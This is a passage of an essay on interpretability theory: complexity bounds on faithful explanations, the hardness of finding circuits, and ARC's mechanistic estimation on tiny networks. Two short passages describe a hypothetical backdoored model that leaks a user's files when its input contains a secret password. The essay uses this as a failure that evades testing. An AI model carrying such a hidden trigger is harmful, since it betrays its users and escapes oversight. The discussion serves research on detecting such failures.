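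Suzuki and Wang also consider the objection that a long explanation can be easy to follow if it is regular, like the digits 01 written a million times. They reply that a very short program can produce the same text, so a short explanation also exists. The length that matters for the reader is the length of the explanation after its author has used every repetition to shorten it. If millions of the summaries in the tree followed one rule, the reader could check that rule instead of the individual summaries.

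### Errors and repeated checks

A reader with unlimited time would still make mistakes. If she judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent, the probability that she judges 100 steps correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The argument goes back to David Hume. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, note that even at one error per thousand steps, a proof probably contains a mistake if it has more than about seven hundred steps.

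If a second person checks every step independently and the two resolve all their disagreements correctly, a mistake remains only where both make it, which happens at one step in 10,000.

| Steps | All judged correctly, one checker | All judged correctly, two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically never | 37% |

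Two checkers can therefore check an explanation a hundred times as long as one checker can, with the same reliability, and a third would multiply the length by a hundred again. But checkers are seldom independent, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes and two people can be misled by the same label. If a tenth of the mistakes are ones that everybody makes, one step in a thousand stays wrong no matter how many people check it, and an explanation of seven hundred steps is again more likely than not to contain a mistake.

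The 37 per cent is not the probability that the explanation is true. If a 100-step explanation contains one faulty step, a reader who checks every step has a 99 per cent chance of catching it, and the chance would be the same with 10,000 steps. Errors accumulate fastest for someone who calculates everything herself, because each result feeds into the next. When she checks steps that someone else has written, the number of faults the author left in them matters more.

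Random checks save time, but they reliably find only common faults. If 3 per cent of the steps in an explanation are faulty, a random sample of 100 steps has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty step. If only one step out of 10,000 is faulty, the same sample has a 1 per cent chance of including it, and the reader would have to check 9,500 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random checks can therefore show that faults are rare but not that there are none, and a single wrong sign in a chain of reasoning can reverse the conclusion.

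It makes more sense to check the steps on which most of the others depend. Viteri and DeDeo examined the structure of 48 proofs that mathematicians wrote using Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and four human texts, including Euclid's geometry. In both kinds, most claims supported few later claims, while a small number had hundreds of times the average influence. Checking these first would protect much of the argument, though an error in a step that few others depend on could still be missed.

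Viteri and DeDeo mainly argue that a proof can be more reliable than a single chain of reasoning of the same length, because several lines of reasoning often support the same claim. At 1 per cent error per step, a chain of 100 steps fails 63 per cent of the time. If the 100 steps instead form two independent lines of 50 that lead to the same conclusion, both lines fail only 16 per cent of the time. Viteri and DeDeo also modelled how readers come to believe a proof, allowing a plausible conclusion to increase confidence in the claims behind it. When they applied the model to a Coq proof of the four-colour theorem, cut off at 12,407 claims, with the same error rate, the average degree of belief in the theorem was about 99 per cent.

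That result concerns confidence, and they acknowledge that the same kind of model can represent belief in something false. They also note that the effect cannot occur in a simple chain or an ordinary tree, so it cannot support a trace that follows a single route through a network. An explanation is better supported if an ablation test and an argument from the weights both support the same intermediate claim, and a mistake in one would not affect the other.

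Mathematicians can also often repair a gap in a proof and keep the theorem, a protection that explanations of networks mostly lack. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) acknowledges that published proofs often contain errors, and cites Jeremy Avigad's argument that standard methods work partly because they are robust against small ones. An explanation of a network has to describe the computation the network actually performs, so finding another way to reach the same output does not repair it.

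### Must a checker grasp the whole?

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about this question since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. To prove this, they supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. It must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list. But no map containing one of these arrangements can be the smallest that needs five colours, so no map needs five. According to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026), the list had 1,834 arrangements, and a program checked each one.

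Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, retell Appel's story of an early talk about the result, where listeners disagreed about which part of the proof to distrust. Those over forty could not believe a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculations.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what counts as a proof. Traditional proofs convince people, mathematicians can formalise them, and a person can survey them. Nobody could survey the new proof, because checking the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime. Mathematicians trust those calculations because of their experience with computers, so in Tymoczko's view Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their proof with an experiment, and mathematicians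 now knew a theorem partly from experience.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of checking it. A good mathematician's complicated proof does not become a different kind of proof because someone cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new, since people's calculations have it too. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience, and added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

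Much of the disagreement comes from the word "survey". Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes means taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes means verifying it step by step. Tymoczko himself admitted that a printout of all the calculations would be of little use to mathematicians. Secco and Pereira suggest using O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can verify each step, and globally surveyable if a person can see that the steps are enough to prove the theorem.

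Checking each step of an argument separately is not sufficient. As Appel and Haken recount, Augustus De Morgan proved in the nineteenth century that five countries cannot all border one another. Amateurs kept rediscovering this proof and believing they had solved the four-colour problem. Their steps could all be correct, but the four-colour theorem does not follow, because a map might need five colours for some other reason.

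By contrast, no person can verify all the steps of the computer proof, but its overall argument is short. According to Edward Swart, every proof by cases has three parts: the theorem holds if all the cases have a certain property, the list of cases is complete, and every case on the list has the property. A reader can keep these three claims in mind at once whether the list has four cases or 1,834.

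Kenneth Appel proposed that the part of a proof nobody can read should be easy to replicate. Anyone with doubts could inspect the program, or write another one and run it on the same cases. This resembles Ludwig Wittgenstein's view of surveyability. According to Enayat's *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026), that view requires that people can reproduce a proof and recognise it as the same proof, but not that the proof is short or easy. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a similar policy for computer-assisted proofs from the journal *Annals of Mathematics*. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. The computer part has to be "surveyable", which the editors take to mean that "an interested person can readily check that the code is essentially operating as claimed".

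AI-written proofs have widened the gap between checking a proof and understanding it. A program can confirm every step of a formal proof, but people still have to establish what the proved statement means, as *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) observes that AI-written texts often lack the overview a reader needs to decide whether an argument is worth reading. These texts also tend to be longer than necessary. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, estimates that AI-written formal proofs achieve 31 per cent of the logical compression available to them, compared with 73 per cent for proofs in mathlib, a large library written mostly by people.

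To check an explanation of a network, a person needs both kinds of surveyability, but other people or programs can verify the individual steps for her. She still has to see why those steps are enough for the conclusion, or she will not know what their work has established. Her working memory matters most for this task, so the top level of an explanation should contain only a few claims, like Swart's three.

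Every case in the four-colour proof had to pass the same exactly defined test, a large advantage that claims such as "this feature stands for Paris" lack. Before handing over a thousand such claims for checking, an author has to specify what observation would show each one to be false.

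## Does theory rule out explanations that are both short and complete?

A person could check a complete explanation of a large model only if the explanation were short enough to read in full. Several researchers have argued that no explanation can be both complete and that short, and some have tried to prove it.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the argument informally in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes, but researchers want an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory, which means less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If such a short explanation existed, someone could probably have built a far smaller and more efficient model instead. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules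 could recognise a pedestrian in an image, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

A large file is weak evidence by itself that a model has no short and complete explanation, because training can spread a simple function over many weights. One sentence would completely explain the behaviour of a million-neuron network that outputs the distance between *a* and *b*. The essay also mentions that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that part of the file is redundant.

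Hinton's remark is better evidence, because it is about the task. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules for recognising objects or producing fluent text, and their programs never came close to what trained networks do. This makes a short program unlikely, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

The essay in AI Frontiers also argues that compressing an explanation to its core features loses the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule gets right, and the risks are often in those situations. Similarly, the rule "add -ed" gives the past tense of thousands of English verbs but fails for "go" and "take". A complete explanation also needs a list of about two hundred exceptions, which makes up nearly all of its length.

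### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite expectation, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A network generalises if it uses regularities in its training examples to solve cases it has not seen. Regularities also make shorter descriptions possible. One equation and a starting point can describe all the positions of a swinging pendulum, while random noise has no description shorter than itself. A network trained on random labels can memorise them, but it has no regularities to generalise from. So a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularities, and an explanation can use them to be brief.

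This is a good reason to expect a description shorter than the data, but not necessarily one short enough for a person to read. If someone compressed a terabyte of weights a thousandfold, the resulting gigabyte would still take about two years to read without a break. A short description might also depend on concepts that people do not have.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. The field's dependence on the principle isn't evidence for it, so the evidence has to come from individual networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite cases in which researchers found genuine algorithms, but concede that models may also rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics.

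The principle therefore conflicts less with the argument about edge cases than it appears to. As with the verbs, a network's general rules could be short and understandable even if its exceptions fill gigabytes.

### The theorem of Suzuki and Wang

Suzuki and Wang turn the informal argument into an inequality. They measure how complicated an output is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a million digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. The complexity of an output *y* given an input *x*, written *C*(*y*|*x*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when it can read *x*.

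The measure of the model's performance is the surprise of the correct output, −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*), where *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives that output. A probability of 1/8 gives a surprise of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a surprise of zero.

An explanation *e* counts as completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. With ℓ for the length of the explanation in bits, the theorem states:

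−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

The constant *c* is negative and does not depend on the model. The same inequality holds for averages over all the inputs and correct outputs that the model meets. The proof shows how to turn the explanation into a program that prints the output:

1. The interpreter reads the explanation and calculates the probability of every possible output.
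2. It arranges the outputs along a line of length 1 and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. Pointing to a stretch of length 1/8 takes about three binary digits. In general, the number of digits is about equal to the surprise.
3. The explanation and these digits together are enough to recover the output. They can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces it, except by the length of the fixed programs involved and a few bits that mark where the explanation ends.

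If the correct outputs are complex, either the model often assigns them low probability or its complete explanation is long. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma, because a complex environment, a good model, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

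Randomness in the outputs does not lengthen the explanation. A thousand coin tosses have a complexity of about a thousand bits, but even an ideal model has a surprise of a thousand bits, so "the coin is fair" can be a complete explanation. The bound requires a long explanation only where the outputs are complex and the model still predicts them confidently. Suzuki and Wang show this by replacing complexity with entropy, the average surprise of an ideal predictor. No model can have a lower average surprise, so the inequality then holds however short the explanation is.

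Telephone numbers are complex and predictable in this sense. A person's number is the same each time you look it up, but no rule derives it from their name. A model that always gives the right numbers must therefore contain them, and so must a complete explanation of the model.

### What the bound requires in practice

The table shows the longest explanation that the inequality could require if the model were certain of every correct output. It omits the constant and counts seven bits per character. The tokens come from a vocabulary of 100,000, so each carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits.

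| Output to explain | Highest possible complexity | Longest explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 17 bits | 3 characters |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 16,600 bits | 2,400 characters, about 500 words |
| A million ten-digit telephone numbers | 33 million bits | 4.7 million characters, about a million words |

The bound hardly restricts an explanation of a single token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the minimum length it sets is at most about a page, and usually much less, because ordinary prose is partly predictable from grammar and context, which lowers its complexity, and the model's remaining uncertainty counts as surprise. The minimum comes closest to a full page when the model recites arbitrary text it has memorised.

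The bound is severe only for behaviour over many inputs. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as its explanation for any single input, apart from a constant. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this alone requires no more than a page. But the theorem also allows a list of a million questions to count as one input and the list of answers as one output, which gives the table's figure of a million words for the directory. If a language model can reproduce a large number of arbitrary facts, a complete explanation of it must be long enough to contain them all.

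Nobody can calculate the exact requirement for a real model. Finding a short program for an object shows that its complexity is low, but no general method can prove that no shorter program exists. Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of computing their measure in practice. They rely on a hypothesis like Hinton's that fluent text is complex in the relevant sense, given that no program produced it well before large models. The requirement can't exceed the combined length of the weights and the code that runs them.

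These figures concern only the model's outputs, but Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also covers internal states if one adds them to the output. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, the stream at one token position takes up 2.1 million bits across all layers. A trace that reproduces all these numbers could need up to about 65,000 words for a single token. It may need far fewer, because the numbers may follow from one another in simple ways, but the theorem restricts complete traces much more than it restricts explanations of a single output.

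### What the reader already knows

The constant *c* matters a lot at these lengths because it includes the size of the interpreter, the program that turns an explanation into probabilities. The proof subtracts three times the interpreter's length, although a tighter estimate in the last step would reduce this to about one times its length. Even then, the bound for a 1,000-token answer falls to zero if the interpreter is longer than about 2 kilobytes. An interpreter for explanations in English would have to be longer than that, because no program of that size can understand English.

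The same is true of a human reader, who acts as the interpreter. Someone who knows French history can understand "the model lists the French presidents in order", while another reader needs the names. The explanation can be shorter for the first reader because she already knows part of it. The theorem therefore limits how much an explanation can leave out only where the model contains information that the reader lacks.

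Suzuki and Wang also assume that an excessively long explanation cannot be interpretable. This is right if a person has to read all of it, but the directory shows that she may not have to. "The model looks up the name in a table and prints the number beside it" is a short claim about how the model works. A reader can check that claim and a sample of the entries herself, and leave the other entries to a program. Mathematicians who accept the four-colour theorem similarly rely on a program to check its many cases. Suzuki and Wang's result rules out a complete explanation that is short as a whole, but the part that a person has to reason about can still be short if the rest is a uniform table, which requires that the exceptions do not interact with one another.

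### How often must a simpler explanation be wrong?

The inequality applies only to explanations that are completely faithful. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) examines how wrong an explanation must be if it is simpler than the model. It treats both the model and the explanation as functions from inputs to outputs, and defines the complexity of each as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Its central theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model gives a different output from the model's on at least one input.

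The proof is short. Suppose a simpler explanation gave the same output as the model on every input. The program for the explanation would then also compute the model's outputs, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. A function's complexity is the length of the shortest program with exactly its outputs, so anything simpler must differ from it on some input. An explanation shorter than the weights can still be correct. The million-neuron network for the distance between *a* and *b* has a large file but low complexity, and its one-sentence explanation is exact.

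The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input. For example, an electronic lock might read a 100-digit binary code and open for a single arbitrary code. A complete explanation has to include that code, which takes 100 bits. "The lock never opens" is simpler and is wrong for only one code in about 10³⁰.

Suzuki and Wang construct a similar case for probabilities. They start with a simple distribution and shift a tiny amount of probability from one output to an extremely complex one. An exact description has to identify that complex output, so it can be arbitrarily long, even though a model that ignores the shift performs almost as well.

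Random functions are at the other extreme, with no pattern to exploit. Rao considers a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each input by coin toss. According to Rao's theorem, an explanation almost as long as the complete table of outputs must still be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This bound is too strong, because an explanation could list 60 per cent of the outputs and guess 0 for the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40 per cent, or 20 per cent of all inputs.

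The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that any one of them fits well. Rao assumes that the product becomes tiny, but for explanations nearly as long as the table it becomes enormous. The argument does work for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. Information theory gives the exact trade-off for large tables:

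| Errors allowed | Length needed if the explanation lists outputs | Length needed with the best possible code |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% of the table | 19% of the table |
| 10% | 80% | 53% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% |

Nobody can explain a random function both briefly and accurately, but a trained model that generalises isn't a random function. Most of its behaviour lies between the examples of the lock and the coin tosses, and the theorems do not determine where.

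### How length grows with the number of inputs

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two points in the input space. One can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into a grid of small cells and giving one output value for each. With ten cells along each side, a function of two variables needs 100 values and a function of ten variables needs 10 billion. The length of this explanation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

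But that is the length of one kind of explanation, and a better one may be much shorter. Rao also claims a lower limit on the error of every explanation of a given length, for every smooth function. A function that always outputs 7 is a counterexample, since it is smooth and the words "always outputs 7" explain it without error. The limit can hold only for the smooth functions that are hardest to explain.

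Real inputs also do not fill the whole space. Rao shows that if data with 1,000 dimensions lie on a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent in the grid's length falls from 1,000 to 10. Even then, a grid with ten cells along each of the ten dimensions needs 10 billion values.

Explanations that cover only a small neighbourhood around one input are much shorter. If the output changes by at most 10 per unit of distance and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, a single number is enough for every input within 0.01 of that input. Rao claims that the length grows only slowly for larger neighbourhoods, but the proof describes a program that returns the right value for each small region and does not count the length of those values. The proof therefore supports the result only for neighbourhoods small enough to be covered by one value.

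### Where the errors fall

An explanation's usefulness depends on how often it is wrong and on which inputs. For the network with neurons P, Q and R, the explanation "the output is *a* − *b*" is never wrong in practice if the network only receives inputs where *a* is at least as large as *b*.

Rao argues that a simpler explanation must have some error on average as well as in the worst case. The claim about the average does not hold in general because, as this example shows, all the errors can fall on inputs that never occur. Rao tries to handle this case by replacing the model with one that behaves more simply on those inputs, but the replacement is less complex than the original, so the proof does not reach the contradiction it relies on.

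The same weakness affects Rao's conclusion for regulators that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The proof measures error by the worst case, so for a model that answers yes or no, one wrong prediction counts as much as a million. An explanation that fails on one in 10³⁰ inputs would have a large error by this measure, although most regulators would probably consider it excellent.

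They might be mistaken, however. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains a secret password, in which case it sends its user's files to a stranger. The explanation "The model never sends files to strangers" could be correct in every test anyone runs and still omit the most important fact about the model. This is the most serious form of the essay's point about edge cases, because a low error rate on typical inputs doesn't protect against someone who can choose the input.

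These theorems don't determine where an explanation's errors fall, so its writer can choose where to be precise. Rao proposes that requirements should state an explanation's purpose, the inputs it must cover and the error tolerated on those inputs. An explanation of a medical model could then describe in detail when the model recommends surgery and only roughly how it phrases its greetings. This works as long as the writer knows which inputs matter and can find out what the model does on them, but neither condition holds in the hidden password example.

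### A short description that nobody can follow

The theorems use length as a stand-in for interpretability because length is easy to measure, but a short explanation can still be hard to follow if it is heavily compressed.

A training program shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a researcher writes a program, perhaps a hundred lines long, that trains a small network to add two numbers on a clock face and generates all the examples with a simple rule. The program and its seed, the number that fixes all the random choices, determine every weight, as long as the computer does its arithmetic in the same order each time. Anyone can run the program to obtain the network, then calculate the network's output for any input. The hundred lines are therefore a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition.

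The training program explains where the weights came from, but a person who reads it learns very little about how the network adds. To compute the weights from the program by hand, she would have to repeat the training. With 100,000 weights and 10,000 training steps, that means a billion changes to individual weights, each of which takes many operations. She would then still have to work out how the weights turn an input into an output.

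Kolmogorov complexity ignores this difference because it measures a program's length but not its running time. Suzuki and Wang name this as a limitation and suggest that future work should account for running time. A longer explanation that includes the intermediate results is often better for a human checker.

For large language models, the training recipe isn't even short, because it includes the training data. Ten trillion tokens at 17 bits each take up about 21 terabytes before compression, more than the weights of most models.

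### Finding a small circuit

A short explanation may exist even if no one can find it. No program can find the shortest description of every object. For circuits, one could in principle try every combination of a network's parts, because there are finitely many. But 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated whether a cleverer method could avoid this. They studied MLPs, which have no attention, and restated what researchers want from circuits as precise search problems. One is to find the smallest set of neurons that preserves the network's output on a given input when all other neurons are switched off.

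They proved that many of the problems, including this one, are NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of well-known problems, such as finding the best timetable for a school. Nobody has found a fast general method for these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many of the circuit problems stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit, such as the number of layers, are small. Many also stay hard if the researcher accepts a circuit that is only approximately the smallest.

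These results concern the worst case. Theorists typically prove that a problem is hard by constructing special networks that encode a difficult puzzle, and a network trained on real data may look nothing like them. Programs for timetabling and checking computer chips routinely solve large practical cases of NP-hard problems. Trained networks could be just as manageable, but Adolfi and colleagues' results mean that nobody can assume so. If a researcher finds a small circuit using a method that usually works, they generally cannot claim that it is the smallest.

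Less ambitious searches are easy. Adolfi and colleagues show that one can quickly find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs. Suppose a researcher puts the neurons in some order and switches them off one after another. The output is right at the start and wrong once everything is off, so switching off some neuron along the way must break it. By repeatedly halving the range to search, the researcher can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The guarantee is weak because the circuit left just before that point may still contain hundreds of neurons it doesn't need.

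With more tests, a researcher can keep removing neurons until no single one can be removed without changing the output. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most about 500,000 tests, which is feasible for a small network. The remaining circuit can still be larger than necessary. If one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing either one alone changes the output, so the method keeps both, although removing them together would make no difference. The order of removal also matters, because several circuits may produce the same behaviour. If neuron A can produce it alone and neurons B and C can produce it together, a researcher who removes A first ends up with the larger circuit.

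Other tractable questions can be answered without finding a complete circuit. A researcher can find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another by running the network on both sets and comparing the activations. Checking whether the output stays the same under every combination of failures among ten suspect neurons takes 1,024 runs. That number doubles with each additional neuron tested, but it does not depend on how many neurons the rest of the network has. Adolfi and colleagues also show that some of the hard problems translate into older ones, for which well-tested search programs exist.

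Checking a circuit is easier than finding one. The checker needs a circuit that works and is small enough to follow, even if it isn't the smallest. To check it on one input, she switches off everything else and runs the network once. Checking it on every input can again be infeasible, because 100 yes-or-no values have as many combinations as 100 neurons have subsets. In that case she needs an argument that covers all the inputs, like the two-case argument that was enough for the three-neuron network.

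## How long is a complete explanation of a very small network?

A two-case argument completely explains the network with neurons P, Q and R, but somebody chose its weights to make the argument easy. Training does not optimize weights to be easy to explain. Some researchers have therefore trained networks so small that a complete explanation seems possible, and then tried to write one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to predict what neural networks will do, published a collection of very small networks in January 2026. *AlgZoo* describes models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They also worked hard on a model with 432 weights but did not fully explain it.

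### Deducing a model's accuracy from its weights

ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as an estimate, deduced from the weights, of the model's loss (the number that training tried to reduce). For AlgZoo, ARC instead uses accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right. By this standard, a description of what the neurons do is incomplete until someone can use it to work out the model's accuracy.

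Researchers usually estimate a model's accuracy by sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting the correct answers. Sampling doesn't explain why the model has that accuracy. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the model's structure, but says it has no formal definition of the term.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation. Suppose someone uses a rough argument to estimate that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate for those hundred inputs but keep it at 0 for all the others until it found something in the weights that explained the outputs of 1.

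ARC wants to estimate the risk of failures that are too rare to turn up in tests, such as a model misbehaving only when it sees a secret password. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who has found the three conditions in the weights can estimate the risk by multiplying their probabilities.

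ARC judges an estimate partly by comparing its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Testing a model with accuracy *p* on *N* random inputs gives an estimate of *p* with expected squared error *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The 432-weight model is 95.3 per cent accurate, so testing it on 10,000 random lists gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. To be competitive, a mechanistic estimate must match that error with no more computation than those 10,000 runs. ARC conjectures that an estimator given suitable advice about the network's structure can always do this, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle.

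A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC adds enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy, then averages the squared error over many noisy copies. The advice could also just contain the answer, so the conjecture requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

None of this requires that a person can follow the explanation. ARC wants an algorithm to read it, and expects that for most networks it will be in a formal language, possibly as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. A good mechanistic estimate can therefore be one that no person can check, and whether someone could check it by hand has to be judged separately for each model.

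### Counting bits of surprise

ARC also uses a measure called surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities in bits:

- **The surprise of the explanation** is the number of things its author had to check that could have turned out differently. A yes-or-no check counts as one bit, and a check that would succeed by chance one time in 1,024 counts as ten.
- **The surprise given the explanation** measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation.

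ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses a circuit of logic gates as an example. Eight true-or-false inputs feed two trees of seven gates each, one in the upper half of the circuit and one in the lower half, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
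|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each of the 256 results now takes log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, to specify instead of a full bit. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves about as many, so by itself it hardly shortens the explanation. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the lower half is the exact negation of the upper half. A statement or its negation is always true, so nothing remains to explain. Someone who judged the pattern of NOT gates by itself would have dismissed it as useless. A person could check the 23 points on paper in a few minutes.

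ARC says that someone fully understands a model when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of optimisation used to select the model, both measured in bits. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is ten bits of optimisation. Nobody knows the exact figure for a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits in its weights. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

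### Ten weights

The smallest model that ARC analyses in detail reads two numbers, *a* and then *b*, and must output the position of the second-largest, which in a list of two is the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, so it reads one number at a time and updates the same hidden neurons at every step. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the new number and the previous values of all the hidden neurons. After the last number, the model scores each position with a weighted sum of the hidden neurons and outputs the position with the highest score.

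This model has two hidden neurons, which I will call U and V. ARC first rescales them so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1. This changes nothing in the output, and afterwards the weights have a simple pattern:

| Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|
| From the new number | 1 to U, −1 to V |
| From U to U and from V to V | negative, no larger than 1 in size (−*p* and −*s*) |
| From U to V and from V to U | positive, at least 1 (*r* and *q*) |
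| From U to the scores | positive for the first position, negative for the second |
| From V to the scores | negative for the first position, positive for the second |

If *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* were all exactly 1, U would end up as ReLU(*b* − *a*) and V as ReLU(*a* − *b*), the same functions as neurons Q and P. ARC points out that a handmade model with these weights is always right, but training only produced a model close to it.

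Suppose *a* is positive. After the first number, U equals *a* and V is 0. After the second, U = ReLU(*b* − *pa*) and V = ReLU(*ra* − *b*). Since *p* is at most 1 and *r* is at least 1, there are three cases:

1. If *b* is less than *pa*, only V is active. It raises the score of the second position, which is correct because *b* is smaller.
2. If *b* is more than *ra*, only U is active. It raises the score of the first position, which is correct because *a* is smaller.
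3. If *b* lies between *pa* and *ra*, both are active and push the scores in opposite directions. The answer then depends on how well the weights balance.

If *a* is negative, the same argument gives three more cases, with *q* and *s* in place of *p* and *r*. In each of the six regions, the difference between the scores is a fixed multiple of *a* minus a fixed multiple of *b*. The model is always right in four of them. In the other two, where both neurons are active, ARC found that the two multiples agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the model makes mistakes only when *a* and *b* are almost equal.

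On a plane with *a* and *b* as coordinates, these mistakes fill two wedges beside the line *a* = *b*, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. ARC tests the model on random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so every direction on the plane is equally likely. The predicted error rate is therefore 2/4,096 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

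ARC's tally of surprise is as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which multiple is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| That the two multiples agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

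The middle row seems unnecessary. In the first case, the score difference is proportional to *ra* − *b*, so the ratio of the two multiples is *r*, and the first row already includes the check that *r* is at least 1. The same holds for the other three regions, so dropping the middle row would reduce the total to 36 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that produced the model, since making the multiples nearly equal probably took some optimisation. ARC is "relatively comfortable" in claiming a full understanding.

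A person can check this explanation by hand. They read off the signs and sizes of the weights and follow six cases, each involving at most the two numbers and the two neurons. Checking the near-equalities requires a few multiplications and additions, which would take less than an hour.

### Thirty-two weights

Going through the regions one by one soon becomes impractical as models grow. In the ten-weight model, the sign of the first number determines which of the two neurons is on. At the second number, each neuron can be on or off, so there are at most 2 × 4 = 8 patterns, of which six occur. The next model ARC discusses has four hidden neurons and reads three numbers, which allows at most 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 patterns. The 432-weight model has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers, which allows at most about 4 × 10⁴³ patterns.

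Many of these patterns never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Every region that needs its own check also adds to the surprise. A case-by-case account of a deep network would soon contain far more bits than the weights, so it would be a bad explanation by ARC's measure even if it were entirely correct.

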